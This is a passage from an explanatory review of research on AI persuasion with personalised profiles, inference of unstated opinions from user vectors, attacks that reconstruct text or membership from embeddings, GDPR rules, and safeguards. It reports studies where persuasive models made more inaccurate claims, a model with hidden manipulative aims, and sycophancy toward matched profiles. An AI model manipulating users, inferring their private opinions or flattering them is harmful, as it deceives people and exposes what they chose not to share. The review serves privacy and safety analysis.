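On average, messages with the right attributes did not differ significantly from those with the wrong ones or from the general message. On NATO, messages with the right attributes clearly beat those with the wrong ones, so the personal information mattered, but the general message worked better still, as it did on China. Giving GPT-4 more attributes made no significant difference.

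Messages perfectly tailored to the right attributes could never do worse than the general message, because an operator could send the general message to anyone it suited best. GPT-4 had to fit each message to its reader, which may have led it away from the strongest argument. The experiment therefore shows how well GPT-4 tailored these messages, not how much tailoring could add. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agree that better models or other methods might find an advantage from tailoring.

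Other experiments with written messages also disagree about whether tailoring makes them more persuasive. Four studies by Matz and colleagues, with 1,788 people, found that tailored messages from ChatGPT were more influential than general ones on subjects such as exercise and charity. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reports four studies of political advertisements matched to the reader's personality. Salvi and colleagues describe the matched advertisements' advantage as slight. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three further studies, in which matched advertisements kept their advantage even when readers saw a pop-up warning. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found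 that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

### Tailoring in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, in which 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Some models received the person's starting attitude and a written explanation of it in the prompt. Others were trained on conversations that included this kind of information, along with nine facts such as age and party. A third method used a reward model to choose the reply, from several candidates, that it predicted would most persuade that person.

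On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalisation method added more than 1 point in any study. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive, but it made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. With that instruction, 62 percent of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

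The profile may have added little because even a model without one learns about the person during the conversation. If Ruth says she worries about rural stations, any capable chatbot can address that. The 0.43 points therefore measure only what the profile adds to what the person has already said, not the full value of adapting to someone.

The personalised reward model is an example of the operator's route to misuse, and of these experiments it comes closest to persuasion with a user vector. But it received Ruth's details directly, rather than a vector trained to represent her. None of these experiments used a learned user vector to persuade people, and there may be no published experiment that has. A vector trained on hundreds of answers would contain more about Ruth than nine facts and a short explanation. The extra information might still not help an operator much, since the operator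 needs to know how she would respond to each argument.

### Targeting the belief behind an attitude

*When Information Affects Attitudes*, a 2025 study of political attitudes, used information much closer to what an operator would need. A language model asked participants about an issue they felt strongly about and which beliefs were central to their attitude (their "focal beliefs"). Participants then received a factual argument against a focal belief, an argument against a relevant belief they hadn't mentioned, or an unrelated text.

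Suppose Ruth supports public railways mainly because she thinks private companies neglect rural stations. She may also believe that private railways charge higher fares, but changing her mind about fares might not change her support for public railways. In two large online samples, arguments weakened the belief they addressed, whether it was the main reason for a person's attitude (a focal belief) or another belief, and the effects were still present a week later. Arguments against focal beliefs changed the overall attitude more, and the change lasted longer.

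A belief vector wouldn't necessarily identify Ruth's focal belief, because training picks up which opinions tend to occur together, not which opinions support others in her mind. An operator could more easily learn which belief is focal by asking her.

The experiment suggests that knowing a person's reasons is more useful for persuasion than knowing their age or party. It doesn't show how much tailoring improves on the best general message, because it compared arguments against two different beliefs. Knowing a person's reasons can also serve honest persuasion, since a factual answer to Ruth's actual reason gives her something relevant to weigh.

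### The newest experiments

Current models can be very persuasive without a profile of the person they are talking to. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI moved attitudes 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. The experiments compared AI with human persuaders, so they don't measure the gain from tailoring.

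The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and length, it lost its advantage over debaters who had practised against it. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims strongly predicted how persuasive each type of persuader was. Human persuaders who relied more on stories, open questions or their partner's values did no better than those who relied on facts.

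Participants could barely tell when claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the other side had lied or made things up. This makes it harder to separate persuasion from manipulation. Few people could check or weigh 37 claims in about a quarter of an hour, even though presenting them looks like an appeal to reason.

Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points among people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The experiment tested only single sessions, whereas an assistant that people use every day could repeat its arguments.

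*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more intrusive kind of tailoring, based on people's heart rate and pupil size. Twenty-four people in virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions. In two of these, the model received the signals, either secretly or openly. It moved attitudes 0.57 points further on a seven-point scale when it had the signals (95 percent confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). People moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without.

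The study is very small, and the signals may not explain the effect, because whenever the model received them, it also had instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. It also asked fewer questions in these conversations, which may have made it sound more confident. Giving the model another person's signals with the same instructions would show whether the effect depends on having the right person's signals.

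### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team compared. Salvi and colleagues' main result compares a tailored model with an untailored human, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts compared two kinds of message from the same model. The teams also reported different measures, so although an 81.7 percent rise in odds sounds much larger than a change of a few points, the two figures aren't directly comparable.

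The studies also used different information about each person. Age and party are weak clues to which argument will work, and a model may turn them into stereotypes. Personality, a written explanation and a focal belief are each closer to how the person thinks. The topic probably matters as well, because a message about exercise can appeal to someone's tastes more easily than one about sanctions on China.

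The studies also deserve different weights because their sample sizes differ. The smallest experiments can detect only large effects, so when they find an effect, their estimate of it tends to be too high. The estimate of 0.43 points is the best guide to what a profile adds in a political conversation, at least for the models available in early 2025, because it comes from by far the largest sample and compares personalised models with unpersonalised ones. Even a small average shift could matter in a close vote, but 0.43 points on an attitude scale doesn't mean that 0.43 percent of voters change sides.

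### Predicting who will change their mind

An operator who wants to choose messages by their effect needs to be able to predict how they will change a person's beliefs. Shen and colleagues tested this ability on conversations between 1,035 people and GPT-4o about everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, which was either harmful, such as promoting unnecessary spending, or meant to benefit the user. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

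Four language models then read each conversation and the person's starting belief, and predicted the final rating. Some prompts also included the person's demographics and personality scores. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual changes, and the average change each model predicted. The actual average change was 3.3 points.

| Model | Correlation, no profile | Correlation, with profile | Average change predicted, no profile | Average change predicted, with profile |
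|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.460 | 0.453 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.409 | 0.410 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.436 | 0.430 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.384 | 0.424 | 3.2 | 2.1 |

Only DeepSeek's correlation improved much with the profile. Shen and colleagues conclude that models underestimate how susceptible people are, but their figures show this only for GPT-4o, and for DeepSeek when it had the profile. Gemini and Llama overestimated the change.

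Even the best correlation, 0.46, accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between people (0.46² = 0.21). The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everyone would give a typical error of about 22, compared with 20 for GPT-4o. The models could also read the whole conversation, including the person's replies, whereas an operator would have the harder task of choosing a message in advance.

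Shen and colleagues also tested four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion in text. Only one score, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with how far beliefs moved, and the correlation was weak (0.137). Detecting manipulative language therefore can't replace measuring its effect on people. Akbulut and colleagues found something similar when they counted tactics.

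Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tracked people's beliefs during 255 conversations, nearly all with GPT-5 as the persuader. Participants typically rated their belief after each of the persuader's messages. When the researchers grouped 84 of these sets of ratings by pattern, 44 people had barely changed their beliefs, moving by an average of 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 40 moved by an average of 0.437, mostly early on, and then drifted part of the way back. Ratings taken only before and after the conversation would miss this drift, though asking people repeatedly may also have affected their answers.

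An operator might first test messages on simulated people. Moore and colleagues found that ordinary language models were poor substitutes for real people. A persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false" changed the models' simulated beliefs more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case, repetition raised a simulated belief from 0.03 to 0.92. An operator relying on such a simulation could choose messages that persuade the simulator but not Ruth.

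Moore and colleagues therefore built a simulator with an explicit network of beliefs. For example, the belief that short videos reduce attention can support the belief that social media makes people stupid. Software splits each message into separate claims, adjusts the beliefs and links those claims concern, and updates the rest of the network. Another language model rated how human the conversations seemed, giving 81.3 out of 100 to this simulator, 80.0 to real people and 64.7 to an ordinary simulated person.

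Making a simulation seem human is easier than making it match a particular person. In a small test on one proposition, the network's average error in reproducing people's final beliefs was 0.143, against 0.145 for the ordinary simulator. Using the final belief of another real person with similar starting beliefs as the prediction gave an error of 0.151. These differences are too small to show that the network is better. The results also suggest that two people who start with similar beliefs can respond quite differently to an argument.

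Knowledge about individuals could be more useful for choosing whom to approach than for choosing what to say. The average change across Moore and colleagues' 84 records was about 0.23. An operator who could identify the 40 people who moved, and talked only to them, would nearly double the average effect of each conversation without changing what was said. But the researchers grouped people after seeing how far they had moved, and didn't test whether anything known beforehand, such as a belief vector, could have predicted who would move.

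## Predicting opinions that people have not disclosed

An operator can estimate what Ruth already thinks using only her belief vector and the model that goes with it. Unlike changing her mind, this doesn't require sending her a message, so she may never find out that it happened.

### A probability for every question

A belief vector is a privacy risk even if the answers behind it stay secret. The model combines Ruth's vector with a question and returns the probability that she agrees, even if she skipped the question, refused to answer it or never saw it. In the worked example with two-number vectors, the model put the chance that Ruth believes in life after death at 31 percent, although she never answered that question. Deleting her answers but keeping her vector would not remove this risk.

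Kim and Lee's data cover 68,846 respondents and 3,699 questions, which make about 255 million person-question pairs. Most questions appeared in the survey only once or twice in half a century, so most pairs have no recorded answer. The trained model can estimate probabilities for the missing answers on an ordinary desktop computer, in a few minutes for each year of the survey. Kim and Lee think this could benefit research, since direct questions about sensitive subjects can put people off or distort their answers.

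How much a vector reveals depends on the subject. Among questions missing from a whole year, the model did well (an AUC of at least 0.85) on how often people pray in private, whether they believe God forgives them, and some beliefs about suicide. It did poorly (below 0.65) on wealth inequality, whether the police treat racial groups differently, and where people place themselves between left and right. Ruth therefore can't tell from a good overall score which of her unstated views the vector exposes.

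### When people refuse for a reason

People may refuse to answer a question because of what their answer would be. In the 2023 version of their paper, Kim and Lee simulated this by making the chance of a missing answer depend on the answer, as if people who disagreed with a statement were more likely to refuse. They concluded that their models could accurately estimate opinions that respondents might have chosen not to share.

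The latest revision replaces this with the milder test based on age, income and similar characteristics. That test doesn't measure how well the model predicts opinions when people refuse to answer because of what their answer would be.

Suppose 20 people in 100 hold an unpopular view. Ten of them refuse to answer a question about it, and so do 4 of the other 80. Then 10 of the 86 people who answer hold the view (12 percent), compared with 10 of the 14 who refuse (71 percent). A model trained only on the recorded answers would learn that the view is rare and would probably underestimate how common it is among those who refused. But an operator who knew about this pattern could treat a refusal as evidence that someone holds the view, so refusing might not protect Ruth.

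Researchers can check a prediction about someone who actually refused to answer only if that person answers later. The revision reports lower AUCs for questions with more missing responses. The missing responses include both refusals and questions that didn't apply to the respondent, so the lower AUCs are only weak evidence that sensitive opinions are harder to predict.

### How often an inference is wrong

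Kim and Lee warned in 2023 that organisations could misuse such models to screen job applicants on opinions they had never agreed to disclose. Suppose an employer wants to avoid people with an opinion that 10 percent of applicants hold. Its predictor catches 80 percent of those who hold the opinion and wrongly flags 20 percent of the rest. With 1,000 applicants, the numbers are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
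|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the opinion | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Don't hold it | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| All applicants | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 flagged applicants hold the opinion:

P(holds it, given a flag) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 = 0.31

The predictor is wrong about more than two-thirds of the people it flags, because people without the opinion outnumber those with it by nine to one.

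This predictor is fairly good by the standards of the research. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, its AUC is about 0.88, slightly above the 0.868 that Kim and Lee reached on skipped answers. A similar predictor with an AUC of 0.70, about their result for questions never asked, would catch 65 percent of the people who hold the opinion and wrongly flag 35 percent of those who don't, so only 17 percent of the people it flagged would hold the opinion.

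On the same assumptions, an employer using the better predictor with a stricter cut-off could identify 40 percent of the applicants who hold the opinion while wrongly flagging fewer than 3 percent of the rest. About 63 percent of the flagged applicants would hold the opinion. But the employer may have little reason to make the cut-off stricter. Even with the looser one, a flagged applicant is three times as likely as the average applicant to hold the opinion, and the employer suffers little of the harm from turning away 180 people by mistake.

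Correct and incorrect inferences harm people differently. The 80 applicants who hold the opinion lose control over information they chose to keep private, and no correction can restore that control. The other 180 lose a job over an opinion they don't hold. They can't dispute the inference unless they know about it, and they may have to reveal what they really think to dispute it. A more accurate model would misjudge fewer people but expose the opinions of more, and Kim and Lee expect the privacy risk to grow as models become more precise. Because their model is less accurate for poorer, less educated and Black respondents, it may also misjudge people in these groups more often.

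A model can also predict a person's answer correctly while misstating their beliefs. Malone and colleagues give an example in which a language model had to predict whether a 23-year-old man thought that explaining the universe requires a God. His profile described him as agnostic. The model predicted that he would disagree, but its reasoning referred to his "established atheism". A company that stored that reasoning would have a false record of his religious position, even if the prediction was correct.

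### Answering for someone else

Kim and Lee argue that predicting someone's opinion without consent can infringe their autonomy, especially if the person refused to answer or said they were unsure. Their model makes this problem worse because it can't represent that kind of uncertainty. In the data for the revision, they treated "don't know" and "refused" as missing, so the model learned only to predict agreement. If it gives someone a 0.5 probability of agreeing, that person may have a firm opinion that the model can't guess, or no opinion at all. Converse's interviews suggest that on many questions a large share of people have no opinion.

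People have traditionally seen surveys as a chance to voice their opinions and influence what governments do. Kim and Lee's third warning is that officials who relied on predicted answers instead could disrupt how a democracy forms a consensus and give less weight to the views of people who are harder to predict.

In the revision, the model beats matrix factorisation in every group examined, including those it predicts least well, so it could represent these groups better than existing ways of filling in missing answers. This is a reason to use the model to fill gaps in a survey that people have taken part in, but not to replace the survey.

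### What a stolen vector gives away

An attacker who obtains both the user vectors and the trained model can simply ask the model questions. An attacker with only the vectors has 50 unlabelled numbers for each person, but these can still reveal a lot.

*RAID* (2025), which proposes a defence for recommender systems, describes how attribute inference works. The attacker has everyone's vectors and knows a sensitive attribute, such as religion, for some people. They train a classifier to predict the attribute from those people's vectors, then apply it to everyone else. Earlier research cited in *RAID* found that basic classifiers can do this successfully. These are true user vectors, although they come from people's interactions with products rather than from survey answers.

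Cho and Cheong predicted where people fall on the MBTI personality axes from vectors trained without personality labels. A belief vector probably reveals more about politics and religion, because it is trained to predict answers on those subjects.

A language model can infer some user attributes without a stored vector. In an experiment in *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026), a language model took the role of a company that runs an assistant and tried to infer facts about its users. It was right 55 percent of the time from the user's query alone and 100 percent of the time with the full profile. The profiles were text, so the experiment doesn't show where between these two figures the accuracy would fall with a user vector.

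### Recovering the original text

Other attacks try to reconstruct the text an embedding was made from. In the best-known method, vec2text, one network guesses the text from the embedding. The software then embeds that guess and compares the result with the stolen embedding. A second network uses the difference to revise the guess, and the process repeats. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) reports that the researchers who introduced the method in 2023 recovered 92 percent of 32-token texts exactly in their best setting.

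Elaasar and Lopes tried vec2text on three embedding models, two of them commercial, with up to five rounds of revision. They used 800 texts for each category, each 60 to 80 characters long. The table shows the percentage of texts they recovered exactly, ignoring capitalisation and surrounding spaces.

| Embedding model | Health-related prompts | General prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4 | 24.5 |
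| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6 | 18.5 |
| GTR-base | 14.8 | 11.1 |

The health-related prompts were questions to an assistant, not medical records, and may have been easier to reconstruct because many follow a pattern, such as "What are the symptoms of…". Inexact reconstructions of ordinary prose were usually close in meaning, but Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how often the reconstructions preserved names, numbers or other sensitive details. Each result comes from a single training run.

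*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares several methods for reconstructing text from stolen embeddings and finds that all of them require either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. Access is often easy to get, since companies sell embedding models as a service. One recent method, Zero2Text, needs no leaked pairs or training. It has a language model propose sentences and checks them by querying the embedding model.

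These experiments all used ordinary text embeddings, and the results don't carry over directly to user vectors. Kim and Lee's vectors didn't come from a text encoder, so an attacker can't check a guessed text by encoding it. Cho and Cheong's system has an encoder, but it combines many posts into one vector, which probably makes the exact wording much harder to recover. The danger is greater in systems that store a separate embedding for each item, as TAP-PER does for every past record and an assistant that searches old chats may do for every message.

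### Finding out who is in the data

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. A model usually fits the examples it was trained on slightly better than similar ones it hasn't seen, and the attacker looks for that difference. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) introduces an attack on language models that companies have trained further on private data. The attack compares the model before and after this further training, and needs only one run of each version to test a text. The useful evidence comes from words that are harder to predict. The paper concludes that the privacy risk is substantially greater than weaker attacks had suggested, but it did not test the attack on user vectors.

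Membership can be sensitive in itself. If a survey covered only the patients of an addiction clinic, anyone who learned that Colin took part would learn something about his health. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) reports that researchers have also tested whether a recommender's training data included a particular interaction between a user and an item. The equivalent for a belief vector would be to test whether Ruth answered a given question. An attacker could then separate her recorded answers from the model's guesses and avoid many of the errors in the job-screening example.

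Removing people's names from the vectors may not prevent any of this. *Encoded but Exposed* tested recommenders that represent each item with a language model's embedding, and found that an attacker could often work out which items the embeddings represented, and that this could lead to identifying users. It also cites work that matched people across separate data sets by their rating patterns. Ruth's mix of opinions might identify her in a similar way, but these experiments did not use belief vectors.

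### How the law treats an inferred opinion

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to special categories of personal data, including data that reveal political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. An organisation may process such data only if one of the article's exceptions applies, such as the person's explicit consent, and it also needs a legal basis under Article 6. Ruth's survey answers about immigration or God would clearly fall into these special categories, but it is less obvious that a user vector of 50 numbers does.

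The main authority on indirect evidence is the Court of Justice's 2022 judgment in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20), which concerned a Lithuanian law against conflicts of interest. As the legal blog Inside Privacy explains, the law required people who received public funds to declare their interests, including information about a spouse or partner, and the authorities published the declarations online. Article 9 doesn't list a partner's name, but the name can reveal someone's sexual orientation.

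The court ruled that Article 9 covers data that are "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information" about a person, according to the law firm Matheson's summary, *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*. A vector trained to predict political and religious opinions seems to meet this test, since its purpose is to reveal them. A vector trained on film ratings is a harder case, although anyone with a suitable classifier might be able to infer the same opinions from it.

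The EU is now revising the GDPR. The European Commission proposed the changes in November 2025 as part of a package meant to cut compliance costs (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Article 9 protects only personal data, so Ruth would lose that protection if the law no longer counted a vector stored under a code as personal data. Negotiations with the European Parliament were still to come in late October, so the 2022 ruling still applied.

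The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the special categories in its Article 9 cover much the same opinions. But the ruling came after Brexit, as the barristers' blog Panopticon noted in *Lawful processing conditions and special category data in the CJEU* (2022), so British courts may consider it but don't have to follow it. If a British company infers Ruth's politics from her vector, it is less certain than in the EU that this indirect inference counts as special category data.

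## Technical limits, user control and legal rules

Data protection law restricts who may hold Ruth's vector. Other safeguards limit how the vector can affect a model's answers, let her see and change it, or forbid certain uses. Most of the technical safeguards work only if the company running the system installs them, so they can help a careful developer avoid accidents, but a company that wants to manipulate Ruth can leave them out.

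### Limiting how far a vector can move the model

P-RLHF, which gives each person a shared vector plus a personal offset, has an obvious place for a limit on sycophancy and other extreme habits. Developers could add a penalty to the loss that grows with the offset's length, ‖o‖, or shorten any offset longer than a maximum c:

new offset = o × min(1, c / ‖o‖)

With a maximum of 2, an offset of length 5 would keep its direction and lose three-fifths of its length.

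Some systems already adjust the strength of the personal part. Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Global Norm*, steered a model's toxicity with a shared direction plus a personal one:

direction = shared + γ × g × personal, where g = min(1, ‖z‖ / κ)

Here γ sets the overall strength of the personal part, z is the user's coordinate vector and κ is a threshold. The method treats a short vector as a sign that little is known about the user, so g is close to 0 and the model falls back on the shared direction. The method brought the toxicity of replies 34.6 percent closer to that of the replies people had preferred. However, g does not restrain extreme preferences, because users with the longest vectors get the personal part at full strength. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) attaches a learned user prefix to a frozen model and includes a scale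 factor, which could be used to adjust the strength of personalisation.

A small offset doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour, for three reasons. First, the effect of a vector's length depends on the rest of the network. Joint training can shrink the vectors and enlarge the weights that multiply them, leaving the output unchanged. In Cho and Cheong's adapter, length hardly matters, because layer normalisation would turn a vector a tenth as long into almost the same prefix.

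Second, a small offset can change the model's answer when a true and a false answer are almost equally likely. Suppose the offset lowers the log-odds of the true answer by 0.4. If the log-odds start at 6, the answer's probability falls from 99.8 to 99.6 percent. If they start at 0.2, it falls from 55 to 45 percent, and software that always picks the likelier answer switches from the true one to the false one. The cap therefore protects well-known facts much better than obscure ones.

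Third, a strict limit on each token can still allow a very different reply, because small changes accumulate. If the developer limits the output directly, so that the offset can raise or lower each token's score by at most 0.1, the probability of any one token can change by a factor of at most e^0.2, or about 1.22. Over 50 tokens these factors multiply, so in the worst case the probability of a whole reply could change by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.

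Penalising changes in behaviour is more direct. P-RLHF does this through β, which keeps the model close to the original, but β penalises changes in tone and facts alike. It also didn't prevent the empty summaries for people who always preferred the shorter text. A developer could instead compare the model's answers to a set of factual questions with Ruth's vector and with the shared one, and penalise only those differences. This hasn't been tested on belief vectors in any of the systems described so far.

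### Keeping the vector away from facts

Another approach lets the vector control style and values but not facts. Gârbacea describes reward models that split the score into a universal part and a personal part. The universal part could cover accuracy and the personal part tone, but the split depends on the training data. If Colin prefers a false answer to a true one, the personal part can learn that preference. A developer could train the personal part only on pairs of answers that make the same factual claims, but a preference for a distrustful tone might still bring in some of Colin's beliefs, because that tone and those beliefs often appear together in the text a model has learned from.

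*SteerX* (2025) filters the person's history before building a steering vector. It compares the real history with an altered version to find the words that most reflect the person's traits. This brought the model's output closer to the reference texts on several personalisation tests. The filtering would be a weak safeguard for facts, since a false belief about vaccines may be as characteristic of Colin as his sense of humour.

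Sun and colleagues' method instead corrects the model's internal state when a user's history seems likely to distort a fact. The table compares versions of the method, tested on Llama-3.1-8B with retrieved chat history.

| Correction | Factual questions correct (%) | Questions about the user correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 35.6 |
| Remove the history's effect when risk is high | 80.8 | 25.6 |
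| Adjust gradually | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| Combine the two | 80.4 | 34.8 |

Complete removal protects facts but loses much of the benefit of knowing the user, while gradual adjustment leaves most of the errors in place. Combining the two depends on a good estimate of the risk. With a random estimate, the average of the combined method's two scores fell from 57.6 to 31.0 percent. The method also needs access to the model's internal state, so a business that rents a closed model can't add it.

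### Asking the same question with many vectors

A developer can test its chosen limits by asking the model the same factual questions with many people's vectors attached. The closest large test used written descriptions of people instead of vectors. Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *ConsistencyAI*, asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, and repeated each request with descriptions of 100 invented Americans. They then measured how similar the embeddings of the replies were. The models' average scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.91, where 1 means the embeddings all point in the same direction.

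Replies also vary by chance, so Banyas and colleagues ran a control that repeated each request 100 times with one person's description. Only variation between people beyond the level in this control can be due to who is asking. On this measure, a model that told everyone the same falsehood would score perfectly, and one that chose different true facts for different people would lose points. Embeddings can also place opposite statements close together, as Kim and Lee's "pro-choice" and "pro-life" questions showed.

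The choice of people for the test matters even more. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave models a profile that matched the question, inappropriate agreement on factual questions rose from 16.6 to 21.7 percent, but mismatched profiles made little difference. Kelley and Riedl, whose profiles described age, education and personality, found no general increase in agreement with users' wrong answers. A test with randomly chosen people could therefore pass a model that misleads Colin. A test that asks about vaccines has to include people with strong views on vaccines.

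Averages can also hide the people most affected. Suppose 98 of 100 vectors give the true answer a probability of 0.95, and the other two give it 0.20. The average is 0.935, which looks harmless. A better measure is the largest loss compared with the shared vector:

largest loss = maxᵢ [P(true answer | shared vector) − P(true answer | vector i)]

If the shared vector gives 0.95, the largest loss is 0.75. A tester with access to the model could also use gradient descent to search for a vector that does worse than any in the sample, although the search might find vectors that no real person would have.

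The test shouldn't require identical wording. Akpinar and colleagues found that models used simpler language for people described as having a lower reading level, and that a profile relevant to the question could improve answers. They also found that some models refused to answer because they treated the question as irrelevant given the user's details. The test should therefore count refusals as well as errors.

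### Seeing and editing the model's picture of its user

Ruth can't read her vector, but software can estimate what a model has inferred about her. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version for Llama 2. The researchers trained separate probes for the user's age, gender, education and social class, using artificial conversations in which the attribute was known. A probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. The dashboard shows each probe's best guess and its confidence beside the chat.

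Users can also correct the guess. If someone sets "gender" to male, the software adds a learned direction to the model's activations to shift it towards that value. In tests with 30 questions for each attribute, GPT-4 matched 93 to 100 percent of the altered answers to the intended value.

Nineteen people tried the dashboard. After six exchanges, its guesses about age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time. Averaged over whole conversations, accuracy was 70.4 percent for men and 58.6 percent for women. The participants were mostly students and researchers, so other users might have found the dashboard harder to interpret.

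Changing the settings exposed behaviour that a user would otherwise be unlikely to notice. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first offered direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. When one participant made the same change, the model answered a request for a ten-day trip to the Maldives with an eight-day one. Participants rated their wish to see the model's picture of them at an average of 6.11 out of 7, though some found the picture uncomfortable to look at.

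Training a separate probe for each of thousands of opinions would be impractical. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a study from the research organisation Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder that answers questions in ordinary language. The decoder is a copy of the language model with a small set of trainable weights added. It receives the original model's activations and a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?"

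The decoder learns to report what the model assumes about a user, which may differ from the truth. Choi and colleagues inferred these assumptions from the model's behaviour. For example, if the model directs someone to a driving-licence office in Tokyo, it has probably assumed that the person lives in Japan. The researchers kept only training examples in which the model's replies clearly reflected the attribute they had planted.

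On real conversations from PRISM, the decoder for an 8-billion-weight Llama model identified users' gender 61 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent when the researchers asked the model directly. The decoder matched the model's own assumption 73 percent of the time. With a 70-billion-weight model, the decoder was right 47 percent of the time, while direct questions got the right answer at most 26 percent of the time. Asking an assistant what it assumes about you may become less informative as models improve.

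A model's assumption about a user is easier to read than to change. One version of the decoder read a single middle layer and identified attributes well. When Choi and colleagues used it to edit the activations, the decoder's reading changed, but the model's behaviour changed much less. A version connected to every layer worked better. A dashboard built on the first version could show Ruth that her correction had succeeded while the assistant behaved almost as before.

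Other studies support looking inside the model. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, train an assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency*, found that showing people information about a chatbot's activations helped them judge how its behaviour was drifting. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) examines how models invent details about users, using tasks such as describing a user's home from a few known facts. It argues that models' self-monitoring is misleading.

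These tools read what a model infers from text, and they would need new tests before being applied to a learned user vector. The two main experiments mostly covered broad attributes such as age and nationality, which are probably easier to read than someone's reasons for opposing a vaccine mandate. An operator with bad intentions could also use the tools, because a display that shows Ruth what the model has inferred about her could show the operator the same thing.

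### Vectors made from readable profiles

Ruth could check a written profile more easily than a set of probes. *Demystifying Embedding Spaces using Large Language Models* (2023) trained a language model to interpret embeddings, for example by writing a user's profile from a recommender's embedding of that user. But correcting the profile won't change the recommendations if the system still uses the original vector.

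Tan and colleagues built BLUE, a system in which a language model writes a profile from a person's shopping or review history and a frozen embedding model turns the profile into a vector. Training rewards the language model when the vector lies close to the next item the person chose and far from other items. It adds a reward when the language model can pick out that item in a multiple-choice question using only the profile.

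For books on Amazon, a vector made from BLUE's profile alone ranked the person's next item in the top ten of 100 candidates 46.6 percent of the time, compared with 39.8 percent for profiles from an untrained profile writer. Adding the person's last ten interactions to BLUE's profile raised the figure to 51.6 percent. Without the embedding model's reward it fell to 41.2 percent, so the vectors helped train the writer to produce better profiles.

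If the vector comes only from the profile, Ruth can delete a sentence and the vector will change. The more accurate version is harder to control because it also uses her recent history, so an interest she deletes from the profile could return through her purchases. Developers of a belief vector would face the same choice between using only a statement of views that Ruth has approved and adding her recent conversations. BLUE's tests covered products and places, so they don't show whether a short profile can represent political or moral beliefs as well as a trained vector can.

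### Deletion, local storage and added noise

Control over the vector also reduces the risk of exposing opinions Ruth hasn't disclosed. The simplest step is to store less information about her. *Less Is Personal* (2026) shortened user profiles from 741 to 512 tokens on average, and its index of output quality fell only from 100.2 to 99.9. But replacing a profile with similar content from another person lowered the index just to 99.1, so the index may miss much of what is personal.

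Deleting Ruth's vector is quick, but the shared parts of the system have also learned from her answers. To remove that influence completely, the company has to retrain them without her data. A company could afford to retrain a small model like Kim and Lee's every month, leaving out everyone who had asked to be removed. Retraining a system that also adjusts a large language model would cost far more. Even after deletion, a company could calculate a new vector if it obtained more of Ruth's writing.

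Storing the vector on Ruth's phone would keep it out of a central database that someone could steal. Its 128 numbers take up only about half a kilobyte, so it would easily fit. But if the language model runs on the company's servers, the phone has to send the vector or the soft prefix with each request, and Ruth has to trust the company not to keep it. Running the model on the phone avoids this, but the model has to be smaller. It also makes testing harder, because the company can't check how the model behaves with vectors it never sees.

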